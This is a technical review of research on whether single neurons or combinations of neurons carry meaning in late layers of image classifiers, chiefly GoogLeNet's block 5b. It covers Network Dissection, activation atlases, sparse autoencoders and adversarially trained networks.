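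Let φ(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer. For neuron *i*, the researchers searched held-out images for those with the highest values of φ(x) · e(i), where e(i) is the direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all others. They then did the same for φ(x) · v, where v is a random direction. They used AlexNet and a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

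The researchers judged the results by eye, putting the top images for each neuron or direction in a row and describing what they shared. One neuron in the digit network seemed to respond to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. In AlexNet, the rows of images also looked meaningful for both single neurons and random directions. The researchers concluded that meaning in a network's late layers belongs to "the space, rather than the individual units".

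This is weak evidence that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. The researchers did not report how many rows were coherent, and they did not ask anyone to judge the rows without knowing which came from neurons. We would also expect almost any direction in a late layer of a good classifier to give coherent rows, because photographs of the same class produce similar activations and so have similar values along any direction. Suppose the averages of 1,000 classes along a random direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest average will be about 3.2 and the next about 2.9. If photographs within a class differ from their average by only about 0.1, most of the top ten will come from a single class, and the row will look coherent even though the direction was random.

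### Scoring a neuron against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this inspection with a score. They combined several image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. To compare a neuron with a concept, the program takes three steps:

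1. It collects the neuron's activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. It enlarges the neuron's map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the map exceeds this threshold.
3. It compares the marked pixels with those that carry the concept's label, over the whole dataset.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

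Suppose a neuron marks 1,000,000 pixels, 800,000 pixels are labeled "dog", and 200,000 pixels are both marked and labeled. The IoU is 200,000 / 1,600,000 = 0.125. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this one counts as a dog detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks show something else.

The threshold is low enough that a neuron can pass it for several unrelated concepts. Suppose the pixels a neuron marks are split equally among twelve unrelated concepts, and each concept covers as many pixels as the neuron marks in total. The neuron's IoU for each concept is 1/23, or about 0.043, so it passes for all twelve. The method keeps only the highest-scoring label, so a neuron like 55 of 4e, which responds to both cats and cars, can look like a detector for one thing.

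However, the method gives low scores to neurons that detect small or unlabelled things. The marks cover about 0.5% of all pixels, so even a perfect detector for something that fills 0.01% of pixels cannot score much above 0.02. The researchers acknowledge that a neuron responding consistently to something Broden has no label for will also score poorly.

Human raters checked the program's labels for an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. They found 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer interpretable from the image patches that activated each neuron most. For these 194 neurons, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the descriptions people had written.

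### Rotating a layer

Rotating the layer should destroy many of the detectors if training has lined concepts up with neurons, whereas if meaning is spread through the whole space, it should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the same AlexNet layer, and the number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. When they tried partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more.

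The rotation need not reduce accuracy because the next layer can undo it, as with the output of 5b. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after its last convolutional layer and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene-trained AlexNet and on one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, but the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

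Neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match labelled concepts much more often than random directions do, although classification doesn't require it. We can't assume the same for GoogLeNet's layer 5b, because it isn't followed by max pooling, which in AlexNet favours keeping the layer's neurons distinct.

### How far the two studies disagree

The rotation result contradicts the claim that neurons and random combinations are equally meaningful, but both studies' observations may be correct. Zhou and colleagues show a random combination whose top photographs consistently contain heads, although its IoU for heads is lower than that of the best single neuron. The few images that activate a combination most strongly can look coherent even when its overlap with the concept is poor across the whole dataset.

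The studies also agree on a good deal. About a fifth of the concept count remained after the rotation, so some random directions do match concepts. The rotated layer also still supports classification, so Szegedy and colleagues were right that the information is in the space as a whole.

They may also have examined a different kind of layer. They refer to "the last feature layer", which in AlexNet is a fully connected layer that feeds directly into the weighted sums for the classes. If they tested that layer, their experiment is closer to 5b than the rotation experiment is, but it provides much weaker evidence.

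*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions", which are the individual neurons. This fits both studies, but the article gives no rates, and the authors hand-picked the random directions they showed. They also said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

### Concept detectors in GoogLeNet

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks. GoogLeNet had detectors for more concepts than AlexNet but fewer than VGG or ResNet. For every type of network, training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues then compared the layers within scene-trained networks, including GoogLeNet. They published the counts as a graph and described only the general trend that higher layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. This is the opposite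 of a general loss of meaning with depth, but the number of detectors could still drop at 5b.

Some neurons in 5b match ordinary concepts. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show ten neurons from a GoogLeNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, two each for house, dog, train, plant and aeroplane. Seven are in 4e, with IoU scores from 0.105 to 0.203. The other three, neurons 626 (0.145), 437 (0.108) and 415 (0.143), are in 5b and score well above the threshold. But these are selected examples from a differently trained copy, so they don't show how common such neurons are in the 5b studied in the 2017 article.

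In another experiment, the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons, and added average pooling followed by a single linear layer, as in GoogLeNet. After training on scenes, the modified network had detectors for many more concepts than the standard AlexNet. Average pooling and a linear layer therefore don't prevent neurons from lining up with concepts, though they may not encourage it. The gain may come from the extra width, although widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few new concepts.

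They also trained AlexNet without dropout, which gave it more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. This counts somewhat against the idea that dropout makes the neurons of 5b harder to name, though AlexNet applies dropout in its fully connected layers and not directly to the convolutional layer they measured. Adding batch normalization considerably reduced the number of detectors. They suspect that it helps the network rotate its axes during training. If so, the neurons of 5b may be harder to interpret in PyTorch's GoogLeNet, which uses batch normalization, than in the copy that comes with Lucid.

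### One neuron or several?

A neuron can beat a random direction and still be a poor guide to a concept. A harder test is to compare it with a combination chosen for the purpose. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) does this with directions that algorithms find without labels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used Broden's labels to train a separate combination for each concept. To outline the concept in an image, they computed

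M = σ(Σ w(k) · B(k))

at each position. B(k) is 1 if neuron *k* exceeds its top-0.5% threshold there and 0 otherwise, w(k) is a trained weight, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The program assigns the concept to places where M is above ½. In a second task, the program only had to decide whether the concept was anywhere in the image, using the neurons' average activations.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best single neuron at outlining 75.7% of concepts and at recognizing 88.1%. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered very small areas.

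Fong and Vedaldi also tested block 5b in two GoogLeNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scenes. For networks trained with labels, including these two, they report that combining neurons improved performance two- to fourfold over single neurons. This is the most direct evidence so far that single neurons in 5b capture only part of what the block represents about a concept.

GoogLeNet's block 5b did worse than VGG's last convolutional layer. The researchers attribute this to 5b's coarser grid, which has 7×7 positions, compared with 14×14 in VGG. GoogLeNet's block 4e, which also has a 14×14 grid, did better than VGG. So 5b's low overlap scores may partly reflect its coarse maps, in which each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. But the coarse grid affects single neurons and combinations alike, so it probably doesn't explain why combining neurons helps.

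A good combination didn't need the whole layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, combinations of about 8 gave the best outlines for materials and object parts, about 16 for objects and about 128 for colours. Recognition took about 50 neurons for most categories and about 15 for scenes. Many neurons also contributed to combinations for more than one concept. Neuron 66, for instance, helped outline sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to an animal's torso.

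The comparison favours combinations because a single neuron is itself a combination with only one non-zero weight, so the best combination can't do worse on the data used to find it. The gain shows that one neuron rarely captures everything a layer represents about a concept, but it doesn't show that the neuron is as arbitrary as a random direction. The small number of neurons needed for objects may even suggest that neurons are less arbitrary than that. If a concept's direction had no special relation to the neurons, its 16 largest weights out of 256 would account for only about a third of its squared length. However, 16 random directions might also have been enough, which Fong and Vedaldi did not test.

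They also looked beyond the strongest images. In many photographs of dogs, the best single neuron for "dog" marked nothing, often because its activation never reached the threshold. The researchers ranked the photographs by how well the predicted outline matched the dog. The combination's outlines were informative for most of the ranking, while the single neuron's made sense only near the top. People in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues had similar trouble with less extreme photographs.

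### How selective is a neuron for one class?

Researchers also disagree about single neurons because they measure selectivity differently. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same neurons in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The table shows their measurements of how selective one neuron in the first fully connected layer is for Monarch butterflies.

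| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| Mean selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for the class and μ₂ the mean for all other images | 0.92 |
| Recall among the top 60 | Share of the class that appears among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1 at the best threshold, where specificity is the share of other images below it | 0.82 |

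This neuron is an excellent butterfly detector by precision, since 59 of its 60 strongest images are Monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs don't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues found no neuron in these layers that responded more strongly to every member of a class than to any other image. In the best case, 8% of a class's images activated the neuron more strongly than any image from another class did.

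CCMAS can also mislead because a neuron with a high score for one class may still respond to others. One neuron in the second fully connected layer scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was "orangutan", at only 14%.

Gale and colleagues also emphasize false alarms, reporting that more than 99% of the images above the Monarch neuron's best threshold were not Monarchs. But Monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the photographs, so even a good detector would produce many false alarms. A detector that caught 90% of the Monarchs and wrongly responded to only 1% of the other images would have about 1,117 hits and 7,200 false alarms, so 87% of its responses would be wrong. The 99% figure therefore sounds worse than it is, but the low recall among the strongest images is still a problem for anyone who calls this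 neuron a butterfly detector.

Gale and colleagues tested 25 neurons in GoogLeNet's 4e block that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. Each neuron responded more strongly, on average, to buses than to other things, but the one with the highest IoU had no buses among its 100 strongest images. The best of the 25 had 58, nearly 200 times the share expected by chance, but its other 42 images showed something else. They did not test 5b, but 4e is a block in which the 2017 article still found many recognisable neurons.

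They also showed volunteers 100 optimized pictures per AlexNet neuron, made with a separately trained generator, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers who saw a neuron's pictures said "yes" for 59.3% of the class logits, but for only 4.3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer.

The raters who looked at photographs for Bau and colleagues had found far more interpretable neurons in the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. Even if we count only the neurons they described as responding to objects or scenes, the total is 135 of 256, or 53%. The two tests used networks trained on different data and defined success differently, so 4.3% and 53% are not strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that unreadable pictures are a poor reason to conclude that a neuron has no meaning.

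### Meanings that are not classes

Gale and colleagues conclude that hidden layers of these networks do not learn object detectors. They have good evidence that the layers do not learn detectors for whole ImageNet classes, but a neuron might represent something other than a class. A wheel detector would respond to nearly every bus and also to cars and bicycles. It would have low precision and many false alarms for "bus", even though "wheel" describes it accurately. Gale and colleagues allow for this when they write that some neurons respond to unknown features weakly correlated with a class.

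The scene-trained GoogLeNet has neurons for dogs and aeroplanes, although its training labels named only places. *Network Dissection*'s follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports neurons for "tree" in networks that learned to classify or generate scenes without being taught that concept. In 5b, every neuron feeds the logits of all 1,000 classes, so a feature that many classes share may be more useful than one that identifies a single class.

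This reply is too easy to make if researchers can invent the feature after seeing the photographs. Almost any set of photographs will fit a description that is loose enough, as the turtles and divers fit "something underwater". Researchers could test the reply more fairly by naming the feature first, labeling new photographs for it, and then applying Gale and colleagues' measures to those labels instead of the classes. For example, if the Monarch neuron detects a pattern of orange and black, it should respond to most photographs with that pattern, whether or not they show a butterfly, and to few without it.

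## Can combinations of neurons be found that carry the meaning in 5b?

Some combinations of 5b neurons have a meaning by design, such as the last layer's weights for each class. Fong and Vedaldi found further combinations by training on labelled images. In both cases, people chose the meaning in advance. Finding meaningful combinations from the activations alone is harder, but it could reveal facets, parts or backgrounds that nobody has labelled.

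### Averaging similar activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues started from combinations that GoogLeNet actually produces, each made up of the activations of all neurons at one position in one photograph. They compared single neurons to the letters of the alphabet. A reader learns far more about what people can express in English from its common words than from its 26 letters.

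Their method has four steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and record a layer's activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. For 5b, this gives a million lists of 1,024 numbers.
2. Use UMAP, a program for compressing data, to place the lists on a flat map so that similar lists lie close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average all the lists in each cell.
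4. Make a picture of each average by optimization.

The last step uses the random disturbances of the 2017 recipe but a different objective. If v is the average list and h is the list that the image produces at a chosen position, the program maximizes

F = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This equals h · v multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. Without the cosine, an image could score well by activating many neurons strongly, including irrelevant ones. Suppose v has length 1. One image produces an h of length 20 with h · v = 10, and another produces an h of length 10 with h · v = 8. The first image scores higher on h · v alone. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.8, so with n = 2 the scores become 2.5 and 5.12, and the second image scores higher because its mixture of neurons is closer to v.

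Each cell is also labeled with the class it supports most. This support can be calculated exactly for 5b, because only averaging and a weighted sum follow it. For earlier blocks, Carter and colleagues approximate it with a gradient, and they warn that the labels of early layers are fairly arbitrary.

### What the atlas shows in late layers

The article describes the atlas of 4c in the most detail. One side goes from animal heads to fur, backs and legs, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. The other side has text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour. Many of these areas support several classes. The watery ones, for instance, support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore".

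Carter and colleagues compared the areas that support "cabbage" across layers 3b, 4c and 5b. They also followed the animal region from 4a to 4e, where a vague area gradually separates into distinct ones. In 3b they saw textures and simple patterns, and in 4c parts such as eyes and leaves that many classes share. The pictures from 5b showed more of the whole object and corresponded more closely to the output classes. For example, sand and water are separate in 4c and both support "sandbar", while a single cell in 5b combines them.

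The atlas gives a very different impression of 5b from the 2017 article. If averaged activations from 5b produce recognisable pictures, the block's depth can't be the only reason that its single neurons produce collages. However, the two sets of pictures also use different objectives. The atlas uses a single position and rewards a small angle to the chosen direction, whereas most of the 2017 pictures use the channel objective. A fairer comparison would draw the single neurons with the atlas objective too. Even this might favour the averages, because a high cosine with one neuron requires the other 1,023 to be almost inactive, which may never happen in a photograph.

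Averaging also makes coherence likely. Suppose each list in a cell is the sum of a part shared by the whole cell and a part specific to its photograph. If the specific parts are independent, averaging 100 lists shrinks them to about a tenth of their size and leaves the shared part intact. In 5b, photographs of one class tend to have similar lists because the last layer has to assign them the same class. Many cell averages should therefore be close to the average of one class or a few related ones, and we would expect pictures of them to be recognisable regardless of how information is distributed among the neurons in 5b.

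Rotating the axes of 5b would change every neuron but leave distances, lengths and angles the same. UMAP would have the same information for its map, and each average would rotate along with the lists it was computed from, so the atlas would look the same apart from random variation. The atlas is good evidence that the activations of 5b as a whole carry meaning, but it can't show whether the neurons do, or which directions the network uses as units.

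Carter and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. The atlas doesn't show how activations are built up from components. It shows "sand and water" as one picture, so a reader can't tell whether the network stores the two separately. The result also depends on the map's settings and cell size, since a large cell can average away an important feature. The team tried ordinary clustering instead of a grid but found the pictures subjectively worse and harder to interpret.

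### A baseball and a shark

A combination of neurons can have mixed uses, just as a single neuron can. When Carter and colleagues compared the activations for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed an activation whose picture resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. It also appears in the 5b atlas among the activations that support "great white shark", though it supports "baseball" more than any other class.

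The researchers tested their interpretation by pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. GoogLeNet's top answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". They then tested ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the most effective size and corner. They also tested patches of random noise to check whether a patch worked only by covering part of the original object.

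This is stronger evidence than a coherent picture, because the researchers used the atlas to predict a mistake and then produced it. But they selected the examples, and they say that not every comparison of classes yields an effective patch. The baseball and the shark's mouth also look similar, with white shapes against red or pink, so the combination may represent a visual property, like the neuron for satellite dishes and sombreros in 4e.

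### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the components that an atlas averages together. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i)

Here d(i) is a direction, f(i) states how strongly it is present, and b is a constant list. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), which trained a variant of this method on 3b, gives equations that reduce to the following for an ordinary sparse autoencoder:

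f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f(i) · ‖d(i)‖

The direction d(i) is column *i* of W₂. Training minimizes the average of L over many lists. The squared term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the sum penalizes using many directions at once. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions but usually less accurate ones.

The earlier example of two neurons and three classes shows how this can separate meanings. Its activations were (2, 0) for a pelican, (0, 2) for class B and (1.5, 1.5) for a chain. Suppose the autoencoder has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can represent the chain as 1.5 times each of the first two, for a penalty of 3λ, or as 2.12 times the third, for a penalty of 2.12λ. The second option has the smaller penalty, so training favours a separate direction for chains.

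The encoder can compute this description. For activations *x* and *y*, ReLU(x − y) equals 2 for the pelican and 0 for the others, and ReLU(y − x) is positive only for class B. ReLU(2.12 · (x + y) − 4.24) equals about 2.12 for the chain and 0 for the others. Multiplying these values by their directions recovers all three original lists.

But the penalty could also favour the diagonal without a chain class. Suppose the network produces (1.5, 1.5) when a pelican and an object of class B appear together. The numbers are the same, so if such photographs are common, the penalty again favours learning a direction for the pair. The top photographs for that direction would all show the same combination and look coherent, even though the network represents the two things separately. This matters for 5b, where objects and their usual surroundings contribute to the same classes.

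### Curves in the early layers

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's first three convolutional layers and on one branch each of 3a and 3b. For 3a and 3b, she used eight times as many directions as neurons. She sampled activations from ten positions in each photograph, favoring strongly active positions because most others show only background.

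To interpret the directions, Gorton collected photographs from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong, which avoids the main weakness of judging a neuron by its top photographs. She also found that Lucent's copy of GoogLeNet handled one normalization step differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly, and she corrected this before she began.

Some of the learned directions separate the mixed meanings of individual neurons. Neuron 44 of the second convolutional layer, which earlier researchers could not categorize, contributes to separate directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine striped patterns. Neuron 376 of 3b responds to boundaries, but most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

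Other directions detect things that no single neuron detects. For example, several learned directions detect curves at orientations between those covered by the known curve detectors in 3b. Gorton tested these directions with artificial curves of different orientations and radii, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of photographs. It is the best evidence in her paper that a combination of neurons can have a clearer meaning than any one of them.

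The autoencoder separated neuron 359 of 3b less cleanly. This neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier sparsity penalty. The double-curve direction then became weaker and the two single-curve directions stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that a learned direction can stay polysemantic and that the answer depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton had independent reasons to prefer one answer for curves, but in 5b it would often be unclear whether two subjects in a set of photographs should be separated.

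Gorton called the paper "a very early report". She believed the examples represented a general trend but did not try to show this systematically.

### Animals in 4a to 4e

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, by Matthew Bozoukov, continued this work in the middle of the network. His autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

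x̂ = W₂z + b₂

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Bozoukov chose k = 32 and used 16 times as many directions as neurons. In 4c, which has 512 neurons, this gives 8,192 directions, of which at most 32 describe any one position. He also made W₂ the transpose of W₁, so the same weights are used to detect a direction and reconstruct it. This reduces the number of directions that never become active, a common problem that he says can affect up to 90% of directions.

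Bozoukov examined whether the branches of each block specialize. He found that directions concentrated in the 5×5 branches of 4b to 4e mostly respond to animals. Those in 4b tend to respond to animals in a particular pose or part of the image, such as those facing left. Those in 4d and 4e tend to respond to particular species, and 4c has both kinds. The 5×5 branch of 4a seems to specialize in complex geometric shapes. Colour directions in 4d rely heavily on the 1×1 branch.

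His measure of concentration needs to be compared with the value for a random direction. For one animal direction in 4c, neurons of the 5×5 branch account for about 40% of the total norm, or length. That branch has 64 of the block's 512 neurons. If the percentage is a ratio of lengths, a random direction would reach about 35%, since √(64/512) ≈ 0.35. If it is a ratio of squared lengths, a random direction would reach only 12.5%, and 40% would be a clear sign of specialization. Many animal-part directions in 4d have values between 40% and 60%, so they are better evidence of specialization in either case.

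Bozoukov also traced a path through three blocks. Directions for animals facing left and for animals facing right in 4b lead to one for animal faces in 4c, which leads to directions for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in 4d. To find each link, he removed the activation list most closely related to a direction, looked for the list in the next layer that changed most, and identified the direction closest to that list. Removing a list removes up to 32 directions at once, so the change in the next layer may not come from the direction he was tracing.

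He found the pictures of these same directions too abstract to interpret without photographs. So a picture can be hard to interpret even when an autoencoder has found a direction that seems to have one meaning.

### The evidence from 5b itself

In a comment on *A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Gorton wrote that she had also trained autoencoders on all layers of GoogLeNet. She said the features looked "really good across the entire model" and that she had found interpretable ones with a single meaning in the final layer. As far as she knew, nobody had done this before.

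She announced a separate post on the final layer, which appeared later in 2024 as *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*. Bozoukov cites it for finding interpretable features among the polysemantic neurons of 5b and tracing a circuit from 5a to 5b.

These reports address the question about 5b more directly than anything else in this line of work. They suggest that at least some directions in 5b have a clear meaning that single neurons lack. They are preliminary, and the post is described in its subtitle as an "exploration". In her comment, Gorton gives an overall impression but doesn't say how many directions she inspected, how many of them seemed to have a single meaning, or how the neurons of 5b did by the same standard.

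An appendix to Gorton's paper on the early layers describes a preliminary autoencoder trained on all of 5b. A small fraction of its directions were concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but most were spread more widely. In 3b, by comparison, some directions had as much as 80% of their positive weight in that branch, and many of these were curve detectors. If most directions in 5b do extend over several branches, researchers who study one branch or one neuron at a time will miss them. But this result doesn't show how many neurons each direction needs, because two neurons are enough to span two branches.

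### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

A neuron's several meanings may be easier to separate by looking at what feeds it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit in the layers below, and that the circuits merely share the neuron. Their method takes the 100 images that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation:

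R(i) = A(i) · ∂A/∂A(i)

A is the activation of the neuron under study, and A(i) is the activation of neuron *i* below it. The program then groups the 100 lists of contributions into clusters and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. To decide which virtual neuron a new image activates, it calculates the contributions for that image and finds the nearest cluster.

Suppose a neuron's value is twice the activation of a hair detector plus the activation of a maze detector, and a sky detector has a weight of 0. For a photograph of a hairy dog, the hair, maze and sky detectors have activations of 3, 0 and 4, so their contributions are 6, 0 and 0. For a maze, the activations are 0, 5 and 0, and the contributions are also 0, 5 and 0. The neuron's value is similar for both images, 6 and 5, but the contributions come from different detectors. A prominent sky doesn't change the contributions, but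 it could distort the results of a method that clusters the activations themselves.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the last hidden layer of three ResNets, the counterpart of 5b. One neuron's images separated into dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and boars. To score all the neurons, they cropped each image to the part that mattered and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Crops in the same cluster were more similar when the clusters were based on contributions than when they were based on activations, and almost as similar as when DINOv2, a separate vision model, clustered the crops directly.

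No people judged these clusters, and the researchers acknowledge that they assumed CLIP's distances match human judgement. A more serious problem for the collages in 5b is that the program divides every neuron into a preset number of clusters, usually two. A neuron with one meaning and two facets, such as GoogLeNet's detectors for dog heads facing either way, would separate as neatly as one with two meanings. Contributions can show that two kinds of photograph activate a neuron through different routes, but a person must decide whether the photographs show the same thing.

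There is also a limit to what such a split could explain in 5b, because the last layer receives only each neuron's average activation, not the route that produced it. If a dog and a maze activate a neuron equally, its contribution to each logit is the same in both cases. The network has to use other neurons to tell them apart, so the distinction that matters for classification still lies in a combination of neurons.

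### What coherent examples can and can't prove

Researchers who present learned directions usually choose good ones, which can be unrepresentative. In *Towards multimodal interpretability*, Fry (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on ImageNet photographs passed through CLIP's image network. The article includes directions for the First World War, taxidermy, and animals eating other animals, and most of its examples are strikingly coherent. But nearly all the directions the autoencoder learned belonged to a group that was rarely active and responded to images more or less at random. A second autoencoder with a quarter as many directions gave much the same result. On average, about 26 directions were active per image, but one image activated 6,458.

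Fry suspected that the autoencoder had too many directions for ImageNet, which covers a much narrower range of images than CLIP's training data. GoogLeNet trained only on ImageNet, so that mismatch would not arise. But 5b has to distinguish only 1,000 classes, and an autoencoder with 16,384 directions, the number Bozoukov's ratio would give, might also have many more than it needs. A few attractive directions from such a set would be weak evidence about the rest.

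Fry's online game avoids this selection. The visitor sees the directions that are most active for a hidden image and tries to guess the image. A commenter on the post considered this the one result that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked, because the image determines which directions appear. A similar game could be made for 5b to test whether its directions describe ordinary photographs as well as the images that activate them most strongly.

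Fry also compared the directions with CLIP's neurons, leaving out the group that responded at random. About half of the remaining directions were closer than random directions to at least one neuron, usually to fewer than five, and the rest showed no special relation to any neuron. This comparison would be particularly informative in 5b, where a random direction of length 1 in the space of 1,024 neurons typically has a largest weight of only about 0.11, while a direction that coincides with a neuron has a weight of 1. If many of the coherent directions in 5b had a weight close to 1, they would support the view that single neurons carry meaning.

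It is also unclear whether an autoencoder is needed to find coherent groups of photographs. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes an informal test on a language model in which plain clusters of activations did roughly as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The examples that activated a cluster most also seemed to share one meaning, although the author had looked at them only briefly. In GoogLeNet, Carter and colleagues found pictures of cluster centres less interpretable than pictures of their grid cells, but they did not compare either with an autoencoder. Photographs of the same class lie close together in 5b, so many methods of dividing up the activations should recover the classes.

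An untrained GoogLeNet would be another useful comparison. Even neurons with random weights scored above chance in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, so an autoencoder might find coherent colours and textures in an untrained network too. Only the additional coherence in the trained network could count as learned.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should test what they think a direction means in controlled experiments, by changing it and observing the effect. This is unusually easy in 5b. Adding *t* times a direction d to the activations at one position changes the logit of class *k* by exactly

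(t/49) · Σ w(k, c) · d(c)

If the sum is 5 for "pelican" and the experimenter adds 10 times the direction at five positions, the pelican logit rises by about 5.1. The same calculation for all 1,000 classes gives the direction's complete effect on the output. A direction whose photographs all show pelicans but which raises "chain" just as much has a use that the photographs don't reveal. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not logits, so it could also include one of the directions in 5b that affect no logit, and that direction could still have a clear meaning.

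## Do deep neurons keep a meaning in other networks?

The pictures from 5b may be unreadable because of the block's depth, the average pooling that follows it or the network's training on 1,000 fixed classes. Nobody can separate these causes by studying the trained GoogLeNet alone, but researchers have also examined late neurons in networks trained differently or for a different task.

### Training against small changes

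Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training photograph that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photograph. The resulting network is called robust because small changes to an image are less likely to alter its answers.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. While training the robust network, they allowed changes to each image of up to length 3, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, moves each value by about 0.008, or 2 of the usual 255 steps.

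They made pictures for neurons in the last layer before the classifier. In ResNet-50, as in GoogLeNet, this layer holds the averages of the last block's maps. They took plain gradient steps from noise or random photographs, without the Fourier description or random disturbances of the 2017 recipe. In the ordinary network, the neuron's value rose easily, but the image looked meaningless and often still resembled its starting point. In the robust network, recognisable things such as stripes appeared, and the same thing appeared for a given neuron from every starting image. The test photographs that activated the neuron most also contained it.

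Most of these tests used nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, but the researchers report nearly identical results for networks trained on all 1,000 classes. The 1,000-class results are more relevant to 5b, because 2,048 neurons have plenty of room for separate meanings when there are only nine groups.

The two networks have the same layers in the same order, so depth and average pooling alone can't make the pictures of late neurons unreadable. Engstrom and colleagues reproduce several of GoogLeNet's 5b pictures and quote the 2017 assessment of that block as evidence that even the full method doesn't reveal consistent ideas in the late neurons of an ordinary network.

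Those neurons may still have a meaning. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2s + 50g, where s is the strength of a dog's snout in the image and g is the strength of some fine-grained pattern. In photographs, s varies between 0 and 1 but g only between 0 and 0.01, so the snout adds up to 2 and the pattern at most 0.5. The neuron's top photographs would nearly all show snouts. An optimizer that can raise g to 1 gains 50 from the pattern and only 2 from the snout, so its picture shows mainly the pattern. Adversarial training discourages the large weight on g, because that weight lets a tiny change to the image change the activation a lot. If the weight fell to 0.5, the picture would show mainly a snout, although the neuron's response to photographs would hardly have changed.

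Engstrom and colleagues show top photographs for the robust network only, so their results fit this explanation as well as the alternative, that adversarial training gave the neurons clearer meanings. The robust network is also less accurate. On all 1,000 classes, it classified 57.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. It may lack features that the ordinary network uses but people can't name, and 5b could contain many of those.

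Another of their experiments raises a problem for combinations of neurons as well. They changed one photograph until its list of averages in the last layer nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. In the ordinary network, the changed image still looked almost exactly like the original, whereas in the robust network it came to resemble the unrelated photograph.

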